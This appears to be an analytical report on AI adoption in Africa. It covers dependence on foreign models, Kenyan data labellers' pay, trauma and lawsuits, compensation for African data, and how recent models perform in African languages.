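The maker of an open-weight model can decline to publish the next version, which would leave a university with a copy that falls behind as other models improve. A team that builds on a closed model is more exposed, because the maker can retire the version the team tested. A hospital would then have to check the replacement before using it with patients.

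Qiang and Liu acknowledge this danger, writing that small, fragmented economies risk "perpetual dependence on foreign AI solutions". A company with a huge home market can spread the cost of research over many customers and gains most from the feedback loop between users and data that Kwet described. It keeps both advantages when others adapt its models.

The World Bank responds that small AI builds local skills and prepares countries for more advanced systems. This is plausible up to a point, because engineers who adapt existing models learn to prepare data and test results, and they would need both skills to train a model from scratch. But training a model also takes chips and money, which experience with adapting models doesn't provide.

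### The case for adopting now

People who want rapid adoption often compare AI to electricity. A country did not need to invent the generator to light its hospitals, and most of the benefit went to those who used the power. Suppose a foreign diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a year in some country, and an equally good local one would take five years to build. Waiting for the local tool would mean 500 more deaths. Someone who favours waiting has to show that owning the tool justifies those deaths, or that adopting the foreign one now would stop the country from building its own later.

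Bill Gates argued that people in poorer places "shouldn't have to wait decades for new technologies to reach them" when the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a programme for African clinics in January 2026, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Rwanda to pilot 50 million AI health initiative* (2026). The two organisations committed $50 million in money, technology and technical help, and aim to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*. That is about $50,000 per clinic, some of it in the form of OpenAI's own products. Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, is a major investor in OpenAI.

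Rwanda has about one health worker for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. Gates said that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace, Fortune (2026) reported. That pace implies a gain of only about 230 health workers a year in a country of about 14 million, and the time needed would fall quickly if Rwanda trained more staff. Gates said AI tools would support health workers, not replace them. The 180-year estimate shows how badly Rwandan clinics need help, but it doesn't measure how much of that help AI can give.

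Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation, also gave practical reasons for the clinic programme, saying it was about using AI responsibly "to reduce the burden on health care workers", improve care and reach more patients, according to AJMC (2026), a US health-care publication. In February her government signed a three-year agreement with the American AI company Anthropic covering health, education and public administration. Ingabire said the aim was AI that Rwanda could apply "at national scale" while staying "grounded in our local context and priorities", according to her ministry's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. She did not claim that Rwanda would own the technology. Her concern with local context brings her closer to Tadesse than to anyone who would install foreign products unchanged.

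The World Bank has made a broader case for using AI in developing countries. In its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill said that AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline" but that "they must hurry". The bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, compared with 18.7 per cent in rich ones, and that 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in rich countries. On these figures, developing countries can expect nearly the same gains from AI with less disruption, but only if they have the electricity, internet access and skills to use it.

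The World Bank's evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is weaker than it looks for much of Africa. The bank says steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but its figure for AI covers a different group, middle-income countries, which made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The biggest middle-income users in mid-2025 were Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Low-income countries, most of which are African, account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use, according to its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). This makes the fear of falling behind more reasonable, but it suggests that the poorest countries will not catch up simply because a tool is available.

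Few African leaders who court foreign AI companies say ownership doesn't matter. In July 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told a Google conference in Johannesburg that he hoped future generations would say Africa "chose ambition over hesitation". He expected cloud computing and AI to reach businesses faster and more cheaply than older systems could have. But the same speech, published as *Address by President Cyril Ramaphosa at the inaugural Google Cloud Summit*, asked Google and its competitors to help build "sovereign digital and AI capacity", and said sovereignty increasingly depends on "meaningful control" over technology.

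Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants both too. That month he was in Silicon Valley seeking partnerships with leading AI companies to improve public services (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*). Kenya signed a joint declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic in September (iAfrica, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). But Thigo describes Kenya as moving from being "merely a user to a creator of technology" (The Standard, *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*). These leaders and Dieng therefore disagree mostly about what to do first.

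### Prices, access and lock-in

Foreign AI suppliers can raise their prices or withdraw access, and this threat grows as a country relies on them more. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic shows how reliance might develop. According to Anthropic, it gives government developers access to the company's models, with credits to pay for their use, and confirms an earlier arrangement that included 2,000 paid subscriptions for teachers. Staff will learn to work with one company's products and may build public services on them. The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains* reported that the agreement has no fixed numerical targets, and neither party's announcement states what access will cost after the three-year agreement ends. By then, Rwanda may find it expensive to leave and hard to tell whether staying is worth the price.

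Foreign AI could also be withdrawn for political reasons. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, warns that the countries and companies that own or host AI infrastructure could use their control for strategic, economic or political ends. The United States has signed agreements on technology cooperation with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute. *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the United States also leads a pact on AI supply chains, which had 24 members in August, none of them African. The four bilateral agreements are not binding, so they would not guarantee supply even to their signatories. But a government outside these arrangements has less standing to complain in Washington if an American supplier cuts it off.

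Mark-Alexandre Doumba objects to rushing into AI. In *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI*, published by Brookings in January 2026, he warned of "a replay of extractive development—only this time, in code". Doumba thinks that arriving late can be an advantage, because African countries can write their rules before AI has spread widely. His first priority is control of data, including laws that require different computer systems to work together. Governments can follow this advice when they buy AI for ministries and hospitals, but they have much less control over whether students use foreign chatbots on their phones.

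How much damage a supplier could do depends on what the country uses its product for. A teacher who loses access to one chatbot can plan lessons with another, but a health ministry that has built its patient records around a single company's model could need years to replace it. The World Bank advises countries to make sure that national systems work with several suppliers, which would protect them if one company raised its prices. This would help less if all the suppliers were American and the US government restricted them together. A downloaded open-weight model would then protect the country better, provided it had computers able to run the model.

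### The questions of fact

Dieng, the people who would adapt foreign AI and the people who would adopt it quickly disagree partly about values, such as how much independence is worth. Much of the rest depends on three questions of fact:

1. **Who is paid for the labour and data behind imported AI, and how much?** If labellers earn fair wages under proper legal protection and companies pay for African data, Dieng's charge of digital colonisation fails on her own definition. If not, a clinic may still be right to use the product, but its benefits to patients do not settle what the company owes its workers.
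2. **How well do foreign systems work for African users, both as sold and after adaptation?** Rapid adoption makes sense only if the products already work well enough to help. The case for adapting them needs local changes to make a substantial difference at a reasonable cost. If adapted systems still fail, Dieng's call for local ones becomes much stronger.
3. **What can African countries afford to build, alone or together?** Waiting for a local system is pointless if nobody can pay for one. If African countries can afford good models for their own languages but not frontier models, they could build the first and import the second.

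## Pay for data labelling and for African data

When RFI asked Dieng to define digital colonisation, she complained that Kenyans label data for low pay with weak legal protection, and that companies use African data without paying for them. Journalists, researchers and courts have spent years on the treatment of labellers but have done far less on payment for data, partly because nobody has settled what African data are worth or who should receive the money.

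### From AI developer to labeller

AI developers often hire labellers through an outsourcing firm, known in Kenya as a BPO (business process outsourcing). The firm recruits the workers, runs the office and sends back the labelled files. Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, has done this for Google, Meta and Microsoft. Other labellers have no employer and log in from home to platforms such as Remotasks, where they take whatever tasks appear and pay for their own electricity and internet.

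Sama's work for OpenAI is a good example of what labelling involves. Perrigo (2023) described it for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the web and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a second model to detect such remarks.

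From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, murder or torture in detail. About three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled them. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them. It could also use the detector to remove toxic text from the training data of later models. OpenAI was paying for Kenyans' labelling work, not for Kenyan data, so only Dieng's first complaint applies to this project.

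Many of the Kenyan disputes concern a related job, content moderation, in which workers decide whether posts can stay on sites such as Facebook. Sama has done both kinds of work in Nairobi, and both can expose workers to horrific material. But Dieng was talking about AI, so evidence from moderators supports her argument only where the conditions are similar.

### What OpenAI paid and what workers took home

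OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. After tax, the junior labellers who made up most of the teams earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior labellers who checked their work could earn up to $2. Perrigo based these figures on payslips, internal documents and interviews with workers. Sama disputed the reported pay and workload, and the description of its counselling.

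| | Perrigo's documents and interviews | Sama's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Share of the $12.50 rate | 11 to 16 per cent | 12 to 30 per cent |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare, and two workers said they could only attend in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

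The difference between $12.50 and $1.32 had to cover other costs as well as any profit. Sama said the rate covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders as well as the labellers' salaries. If there were one analyst on $2 an hour for every four junior labellers, and one team leader on $3.74 an hour for every ten, take-home pay for all of them would come to about $2.19 per hour of junior labelling, or 18 per cent of the rate. The other $10.31 would have to cover tax, benefits, offices, equipment, counselling, management and any profit. Sama gave no breakdown, so we can't tell from these figures who kept the money.

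Better pay would have cost OpenAI little. Doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay would have added $1.32 to an hourly rate of $12.50, or about 11 per cent before any extra tax. OpenAI put the value of the whole partnership at about $150,000, at a time when investors were reportedly discussing valuing the company at $29 billion.

On Perrigo's figures, the junior labellers were badly paid even by Nairobi standards, which is the comparison that defenders of such pay usually make. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that paying far above local rates would distort the local labour market. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the labellers' take-home pay was below the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, then $1.52 an hour. The true shortfall may be smaller, because take-home pay is after tax and a legal minimum is normally before it. The labellers' pay also included a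 bonus of about $70 a month for reading explicit material, on top of a basic salary of $170, so nearly 30 per cent of their regular income was compensation for the part of the job that disturbed them.

### Pay and mental health in 2025 and 2026

Until recently there was little systematic evidence on what Kenyan data workers earn, according to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, ran a survey to provide some and published the first results in *Life After Meta* in June 2026. Fifty-seven workers answered the anonymous, voluntary questionnaire. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

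The results are more mixed than the usual accounts of the industry. After the researchers adjusted for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, although no minimum wage formally covers the work. But none of the women and two in ten men reached the "Living Tariff", WageIndicator's estimate of what a self-employed worker needs to live and to pay for things like insurance, power and an internet connection.

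In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or BPO, and men earned 26,107 shillings, or about $200. These averages are not adjusted for hours worked. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, well above the monthly total for a 45-hour week. Women averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month on tasks such as training, administration and dealing with possible clients.

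A survey of 57 people cannot represent the whole industry. Men and women took part in similar numbers, so one person's answer moves the percentage for either group by three or four points. The respondents also volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for better conditions, at a time when Sama was laying people off. The survey therefore probably drew in people with grievances, which makes the finding on minimum wages more believable, because it does not help the campaigners' case.

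It also fits what the companies say. Scale AI, the American company behind Remotasks, told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. A worker can earn that much and still be unable to cover the rent. The two sides are using different standards, and Dieng's word "fairly" could mean either the local legal minimum or enough to live on. Many labellers now seem to get the legal minimum, but most of those in the survey don't earn enough to live on.

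Irregular work lowers earnings further, which makes an hourly rate a poor measure of what these jobs pay. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a former moderator, under the pseudonym "Lilian", who spent months at a time "on the bench", waiting for work without a stable income.

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest for people who had to look at violence and abuse. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described mental scars, and one had recurring visions after reading an account of bestiality committed in front of a child. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. The doctor examined them for a lawsuit against Meta, so they were not a random sample, but that many diagnoses at one workplace would be alarming however the moderators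 were selected.

The evidence of trauma is weaker for labellers in general. Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents called their work mentally exhausting, which is a much milder complaint, and many had been working very long hours. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, lists low pay, unpaid work and trauma among the hazards of data work. Someone who draws boxes around cars all day is far more likely to face low pay and unpaid work than trauma. Dieng's claim that workers "can be" exposed to traumatic content is about right.

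Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers a support hotline. Outside scrutiny may also have had some effect on Sama. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, ended its assessment of Sama with a list of changes the company had made.

### When the contracts end

Losing the work is usually worse for labellers than doing it at low pay. Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects in February 2022, eight months early. It said this was because OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted child abuse images. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that when managers said they were protecting staff from dangerous material, the workers replied that "for us,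 it was a way to provide for our families."

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would also stop moderating Facebook, cutting about 200 jobs, and concentrate on labelling images and video. It kept working for Meta until April 2026, when Meta ended the contract and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work.

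These jobs matter in Nairobi. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reported that nearly everyone its reporter spoke to there had been a data labeller or moderator or knew someone who had. Defenders of the industry can fairly point to the lay-offs as evidence that labelling made people better off. Nine in ten workers in WageIndicator's survey were worried about the future, and the association's president, Joan Kinyua, said that former Meta workers had nowhere to turn. Some were leaving the city because they could not support themselves there.

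But the lay-offs also show that the workers bear the risk. When Meta ended its contract with one company, a thousand people had to find new work. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value the experience. That is a good reason to want longer contracts and proper severance pay, but not to want foreign companies to leave, which Dieng did not ask for.

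### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, brought the first big case in May 2022. He accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental-health support and union busting, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In March 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook, more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. They said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

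Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear either case because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The courts have repeatedly rejected that argument. In the second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the court reasoned that because Meta controlled the virtual workspace, workers could accuse it of violating their rights without having a contract with it. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024.

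Mediation failed in 2023. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that the Employment and Labour Relations Court postponed another ruling in both cases in February 2026, delaying the trial. More than four years after Motaung sued, the courts have ruled on whom the workers may sue, but the claims about pay and trauma have not gone to trial.

The moderators also say they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Living costs explain only part of that gap, because prices in Kenya are much lower than in the United States but nowhere near eight times lower. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

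The newest case is closer to what Dieng described, because it involves training AI. In August 2026 Muthoni reported that 30 former workers were suing Meta and Sama over work that included labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One of them, whom the court papers call MAE, said that on the first day of labelling everything on the screen was sexual, and that Sama answered a protest with a non-disclosure agreement. Workers who left had to sign a form that bound them to silence for five years. They want the court to void the agreements and award 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each. (The sums don't match, since 30 people at 100 million would receive 3 billion.)

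*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) examines the affidavits, internal emails and confidentiality agreements in the case. These documents give the workers evidence beyond their own word, though no judge has yet tested their account. If it is accurate, Sama's staff were still exposed to disturbing material after the company moved from moderation to labelling. The workers also had to promise confidentiality, which helps explain why so much of the evidence on pay and conditions comes from leaks, lawsuits and anonymous surveys.

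Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability by November. That month the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

### Whether Kenya lacks a "proper legal framework"

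Kenya has laws that protect labellers, so whether Dieng's remark is right depends on what he means by "proper". The constitution guarantees fair labour practices. The Employment Act of 2007 applies to people with employment contracts, including those in an outsourcing firm's office, and Sama issued its redundancy notices under section 40 of that Act. In June 2026 a court confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). Courts have so far allowed the cases against Meta to continue under existing law.

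The laws fit some workers much better than others. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told lawmakers that the Employment Act had assumed that workers had appointment letters and a physical workplace, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). A freelancer who labels pictures at home for a foreign platform may have neither. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said that none of Kenya's five labour laws deals with platform work. Dieng is close to right about those workers. For Sama's employees the bigger problem is enforcement, because a claim that takes more than four years to reach trial is little help to someone who has just lost a job.

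Kenya's parliament has been considering a Bill on the issue since 2024. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that, thanks to a new law, "nobody will take you to court again". He was referring to Sama, which he said had thought of moving to Uganda. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who leads the cases against Meta, objected that the Bill "grants immunity to tech companies". Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) quotes both.

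The text of the Bill, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), supports neither of them very well. Clause 10 would widen the definition of "employee" to include people who work for an outsourcing firm, remotely or on site. Clause 11 would make the firm responsible for any claim under the employment contract, and would bar it from arguing in its defence that someone else benefited from the work. Clause 12 would extend health and safety law to remote workplaces. The Bill would therefore make it harder for Sama to escape a lawsuit, which is the opposite of what Ruto promised.

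Mutemi's fear is more plausible as a prediction about Meta. The Bill does not grant foreign clients immunity, but a client could argue that Parliament had chosen the outsourcing firm as the one workers should sue. That would matter a great deal to workers, because a contractor may have much less money than its client and can close its Kenyan office. Judges might reject the argument, especially when workers rely on constitutional rights, which an ordinary statute cannot remove. Parliament could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Bill that keeps clients liable.

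The Bill may also leave out freelancers, because it defines an employer as someone who has entered into a "contract of service", and platforms usually treat their workers as independent contractors. Some employers worry that the Bill is too strict. A commercial lawyer told TechCabal, in *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, that strict liability could drive outsourcing companies away.

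None of this is law yet. The Senate passed the Bill in August 2025, but it was still at second reading in the National Assembly in July 2026 (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). In June 2026, Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers who said the Senate had not consulted the public, ruling that they could not challenge a Bill before it became law. A separate AI Bill, which reached the Senate in February 2026, also contains provisions on workers, but an opinion article in The Standard, *Kenya's AI Bill must put workers at the centre*, argued that these fall well short.

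Workers have organised. Moderators founded a union in May 2023. Labellers also tried to form one but found it difficult under Kenyan rules, so in early 2025 they set up the Data Labelers Association instead, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The association had 1,100 members by June 2026. WageIndicator partly credits campaigners like these for a small improvement at CloudFactory, another outsourcing company, which now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects, though work on such short contracts is still insecure.

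Two months after Dieng's interview, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for platform work. It deals with pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the misclassification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It covers both employees and the self-employed, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work as within the convention's scope.

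The treaty could therefore help the freelancers whom Kenyan law misses. It is less certain to help Sama's office staff, because it covers digital platforms and Sama is in many respects a conventional employer. Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, pointed out that countries must also ratify the treaty and write it into their own laws. A labeller in Nairobi cannot enforce it until Kenya has done both.

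### How African data reach foreign developers

Developers collect African text mainly with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages in bulk. Speech comes from volunteers or paid speakers who record sentences. Mozilla's Common Voice, for example, has collected volunteers' recordings in Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda and released them free of copyright restrictions, so a company can build a commercial product from them without paying anyone. Hospitals and governments share health records under research or aid agreements. People give up biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans, when they sign up for a service.

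The relevant law is mostly about permission. According to the accountancy firm EY (2026), Kenya has so far governed AI largely through general laws, mainly the Data Protection Act of 2019. The Act requires consent or another legal basis before a company processes personal data. Commercial use of personal data generally requires express consent, and a company needs both consent and suitable safeguards to send sensitive data, such as health records, abroad.

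The Act gives nobody a right to payment. It also protects only data about identifiable people, so properly anonymised scans fall outside it. Copyright law governs text that is not personal, and it protects authors but gives speakers of a language no claim to the language itself. Dieng is therefore right that companies can often use African data without compensation, and in many cases they would break no law by doing so.

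In 2023 Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paid people in Nairobi cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for scans of their irises. The scans were meant to prove that each user was a real person, and users could also let the company train its recognition software on their images. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had broken the Data Protection Act because it had not properly assessed the risks, and because people had not consented freely when the cryptocurrency had induced them to agree. The court ordered the company to delete the data.

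For a junior labeller on the OpenAI project, $50 was about four days' take-home pay. The court objected that such an offer is hard to refuse. Its ruling suggests that payment alone would not make the use of African data fair, since a very low price looks like exploitation and a high one can look like pressure. Companies would also have to explain clearly what they wanted and leave people free to say no.

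Governments can also trade data on their citizens' behalf. In December 2025 Kenya signed an agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion for Kenyan health care over five years. A consumer group challenged the sharing of health data in court, and Justice Mwamuye suspended that part of the agreement. The Kenyan government said patients' privacy was safe. The agreement was for aid and disease control, not AI training, but it raises the problem of who may consent, because a patient who gives a clinic a blood sample has not obviously agreed to whatever two governments later decide to do with the data.

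Zimbabwe turned down a similar American offer in February 2026, and its objection was closer to Dieng's. Its government complained that it would have to hand over data and biological samples with no guarantee of access to the vaccines or treatments that might come from them. Zimbabwe wanted a share of the results in return, which can be worth more than cash, but by refusing the offer it also gave up the health funding.

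### Licences and prices

Language researchers have tried to secure a share of the benefits through licences. In 2025, a group of African researchers introduced the Esethu licence with a collection of isiXhosa speech recordings. African organisations can use the recordings on generous terms, while companies from elsewhere must pay for commercial use. The money goes towards creating more data in the language. This benefits the speakers' community, but individual speakers do not receive a royalty each time someone uses a model trained on their voices.

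The main weakness of such a licence is that it is hard to enforce. A developer who secretly trained a model on the recordings would leave little trace. Even if the researchers found out, they would have to sue a foreign company, which has been slow for Kenya's moderators. A fee could also put off a company that might have added isiXhosa to its products, which would hurt speakers who want a voice assistant more than a fee. The licence makes most sense for scarce data that developers can't easily collect themselves.

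One way to price scarce data is to estimate the cost of collecting them again. African Next Voices, a project by universities in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That comes to roughly $240 an hour, including the cost of organising the work. A company would probably have to spend a similar amount to make comparable recordings, so the figure is a reasonable starting point for negotiations.

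Text that is already public is harder to sell because developers have already copied it. It still has a market price when one owner controls a lot of it and can block access to new material. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit, a discussion website, about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit then held more than 17 billion posts and comments, so Google was paying about a third of a cent a year for each. Reddit does not pass all the money on to its users, but if it did, someone who had written a thousand posts would get about $3.50 a year.

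Ordinary African web users could expect similarly small sums, and sending them out would probably cost more than they were worth. A collective payment is more realistic. Governments could charge developers a levy and spend it on recording and digitising African languages, as some countries do with blank tapes and discs to compensate musicians for home copying. They would have to decide how to divide the money between languages. If a small country acted alone, developers might stop offering their products there, but a levy across the African Union would be harder to avoid. Text in a language with little of it online should also earn more per page than English, since each extra page improves a model more.

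## How well imported AI works in Africa

If the leading AI systems learn mainly from Western material, as Dieng says, they are likely to serve Africans badly. People who want African countries to quickly adopt foreign AI assume it works well enough to help anyway. Tests published in 2026 partly support both views. On some tasks, American models handle Amharic or Swahili nearly as well as English, but in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, models have invented whole passages. In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians who used AI wrote better notes, but their patients did not clearly recover better.

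### Too little text and too few tests

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little machine-readable text or speech. Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, is one. Translation systems learn best from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and most studies of Tigrinya translation had fewer than 20,000 pairs, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). Large models can partly make up for the shortage with what they learn from other languages. A model trained on English text about malaria doesn't have to learn about the disease again in Hausa, but it still needs enough Hausa to understand questions and phrase answers.

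Developers have also put far more work into some languages than others. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. They used a snapshot from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while the languages that gained the fewest, such as Congo Swahili and Namibia's Kuanyama, gained about four. The number of speakers explains only part of this gap. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, has the same number of models as Breton, with about 200,000 speakers.

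Occhini and colleagues warn that this pattern could entrench "colonial power structures", but their data also suggest that domestic policy affects which languages get models. Finnish and several Saami languages have many models for their number of speakers, which the researchers attribute to European Union support for minority languages. In the United States and Australia, developers have neglected every language except English.

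Tests in African languages are scarce too, so developers may not notice when a model does badly. One common test, FLORES-200, contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. It can show whether a model handles Yoruba grammar, but not whether it knows about aspects of Yoruba life that the sentences don't mention. Native speakers could write tests that cover both, but this work has barely begun for many languages. In September 2026, a benchmark for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama (another name for Kuanyama) was still only a proposal in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026). Even AfriMedQA, the first large set of African medical exam questions, is in English, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*.

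### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. To build a tokeniser, developers usually start with single characters and find the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text. They merge that pair into a new token, then repeat the process many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while Zulu words stay split into pieces.

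If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and its translation takes 60, the translation usually costs developers three times as much to process, because AI companies usually charge by the token. The model also needs more time to write the translation. It can take in only a third as much text at once in that language, because its "context window" holds a fixed number of tokens.

Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, measured this ratio for more than 200 languages. They ran 1,012 sentences in each language through the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the results with English:

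relative cost = average tokens per sentence in the language ÷ average tokens per sentence in English

Text in languages with non-Latin scripts or complex word structure often costs three to five times as much to process as English text. These languages include Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. Latin-script languages did much better on average, but that average includes French and Spanish, so it is a poor guide to Hausa or Yoruba.

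OpenAI has since changed its tokeniser. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) tested the GPT-4o version on technical tutoring material and found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English, the highest ratio in the audit. Yoruba is written in Latin letters, but its tone accents probably contribute to the higher count. At that ratio, a 128,000-token context window filled with Yoruba holds about as much content as 54,000 tokens of English. The Yoruba ratio is provisional because the paper treats only Bengali and Hindi as validated cases.

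Extra tokens clearly raise costs. Whether they also make answers worse is less certain, and Teklehaymanot and Nejdl did not test it.

### Scores for recent models

*AfrIFact* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could judge health claims in English and ten African languages. *AfriSUD* (2026) covered grammatical analysis in nine languages, and *AfriScience-MT* (2026) covered translating scientific texts between English and six African languages. The scores below are out of 100, and the ranges cover two set-ups tested in *AfrIFact*.

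| Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging health claims with evidence supplied (*AfrIFact*) | GPT-5.2 | English 83–84; African average 78–79; Wolof 74–75 |
| Judging health claims without evidence (*AfrIFact*) | GPT-5.2 | English 87–88; African average 81–83; Wolof 77–78 |
| Naming each word's part of speech (*AfriSUD*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average 83; Wolof 90; isiXhosa 70 |
| Finding which word each word depends on (*AfriSUD*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average 70; Swahili 83; isiXhosa 56 |
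| Finding which word each word depends on (*AfriSUD*) | GPT-5.2 | Average 57; Swahili 75; Efik 40 |
| Translating science sentences (*AfriScience-MT*) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | From English 49; into English 61 |
| Translating science sentences (*AfriScience-MT*) | GPT-5.4 | From English 49; into English 58 |

On health claims, GPT-5.2 scored about five or six points lower in African languages than in English, and about ten points lower in Wolof. That is a real disadvantage, but answers in Wolof would still be far better than random.

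The grammar scores include no English score for comparison, so they can't show a gap between English and African languages, and few people ask a chatbot to parse a sentence. They do show that AI can handle a language well on one task and badly on another. Wolof was GPT-5.2's weakest language for health claims and Gemini's strongest for parts of speech.

The translation scores measure how closely a model's output matches a human translation, character by character. By this measure, both models seem much better at translating into English than out of it. But the two directions are within a point of each other on COMET, a measure designed to predict how people would rate a translation. The character measure may give lower scores to equally good translations into some African languages, so the gap is weak evidence that the models translate better into English.

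AI models do better at tasks that require less command of a language. Gemini 2.0, an older model, identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic as in English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). A model can identify a topic from a few familiar words, but to translate a sentence it has to understand the whole sentence and then write a new one.

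*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested how well models used information from the same passage in English and in 16 other languages. Scores fell by an average of 0.104 in the languages with the least digital material and 0.063 in those with the most. In the groups in between, the drop did not consistently shrink as digital material increased, so the amount of text is only part of the explanation.

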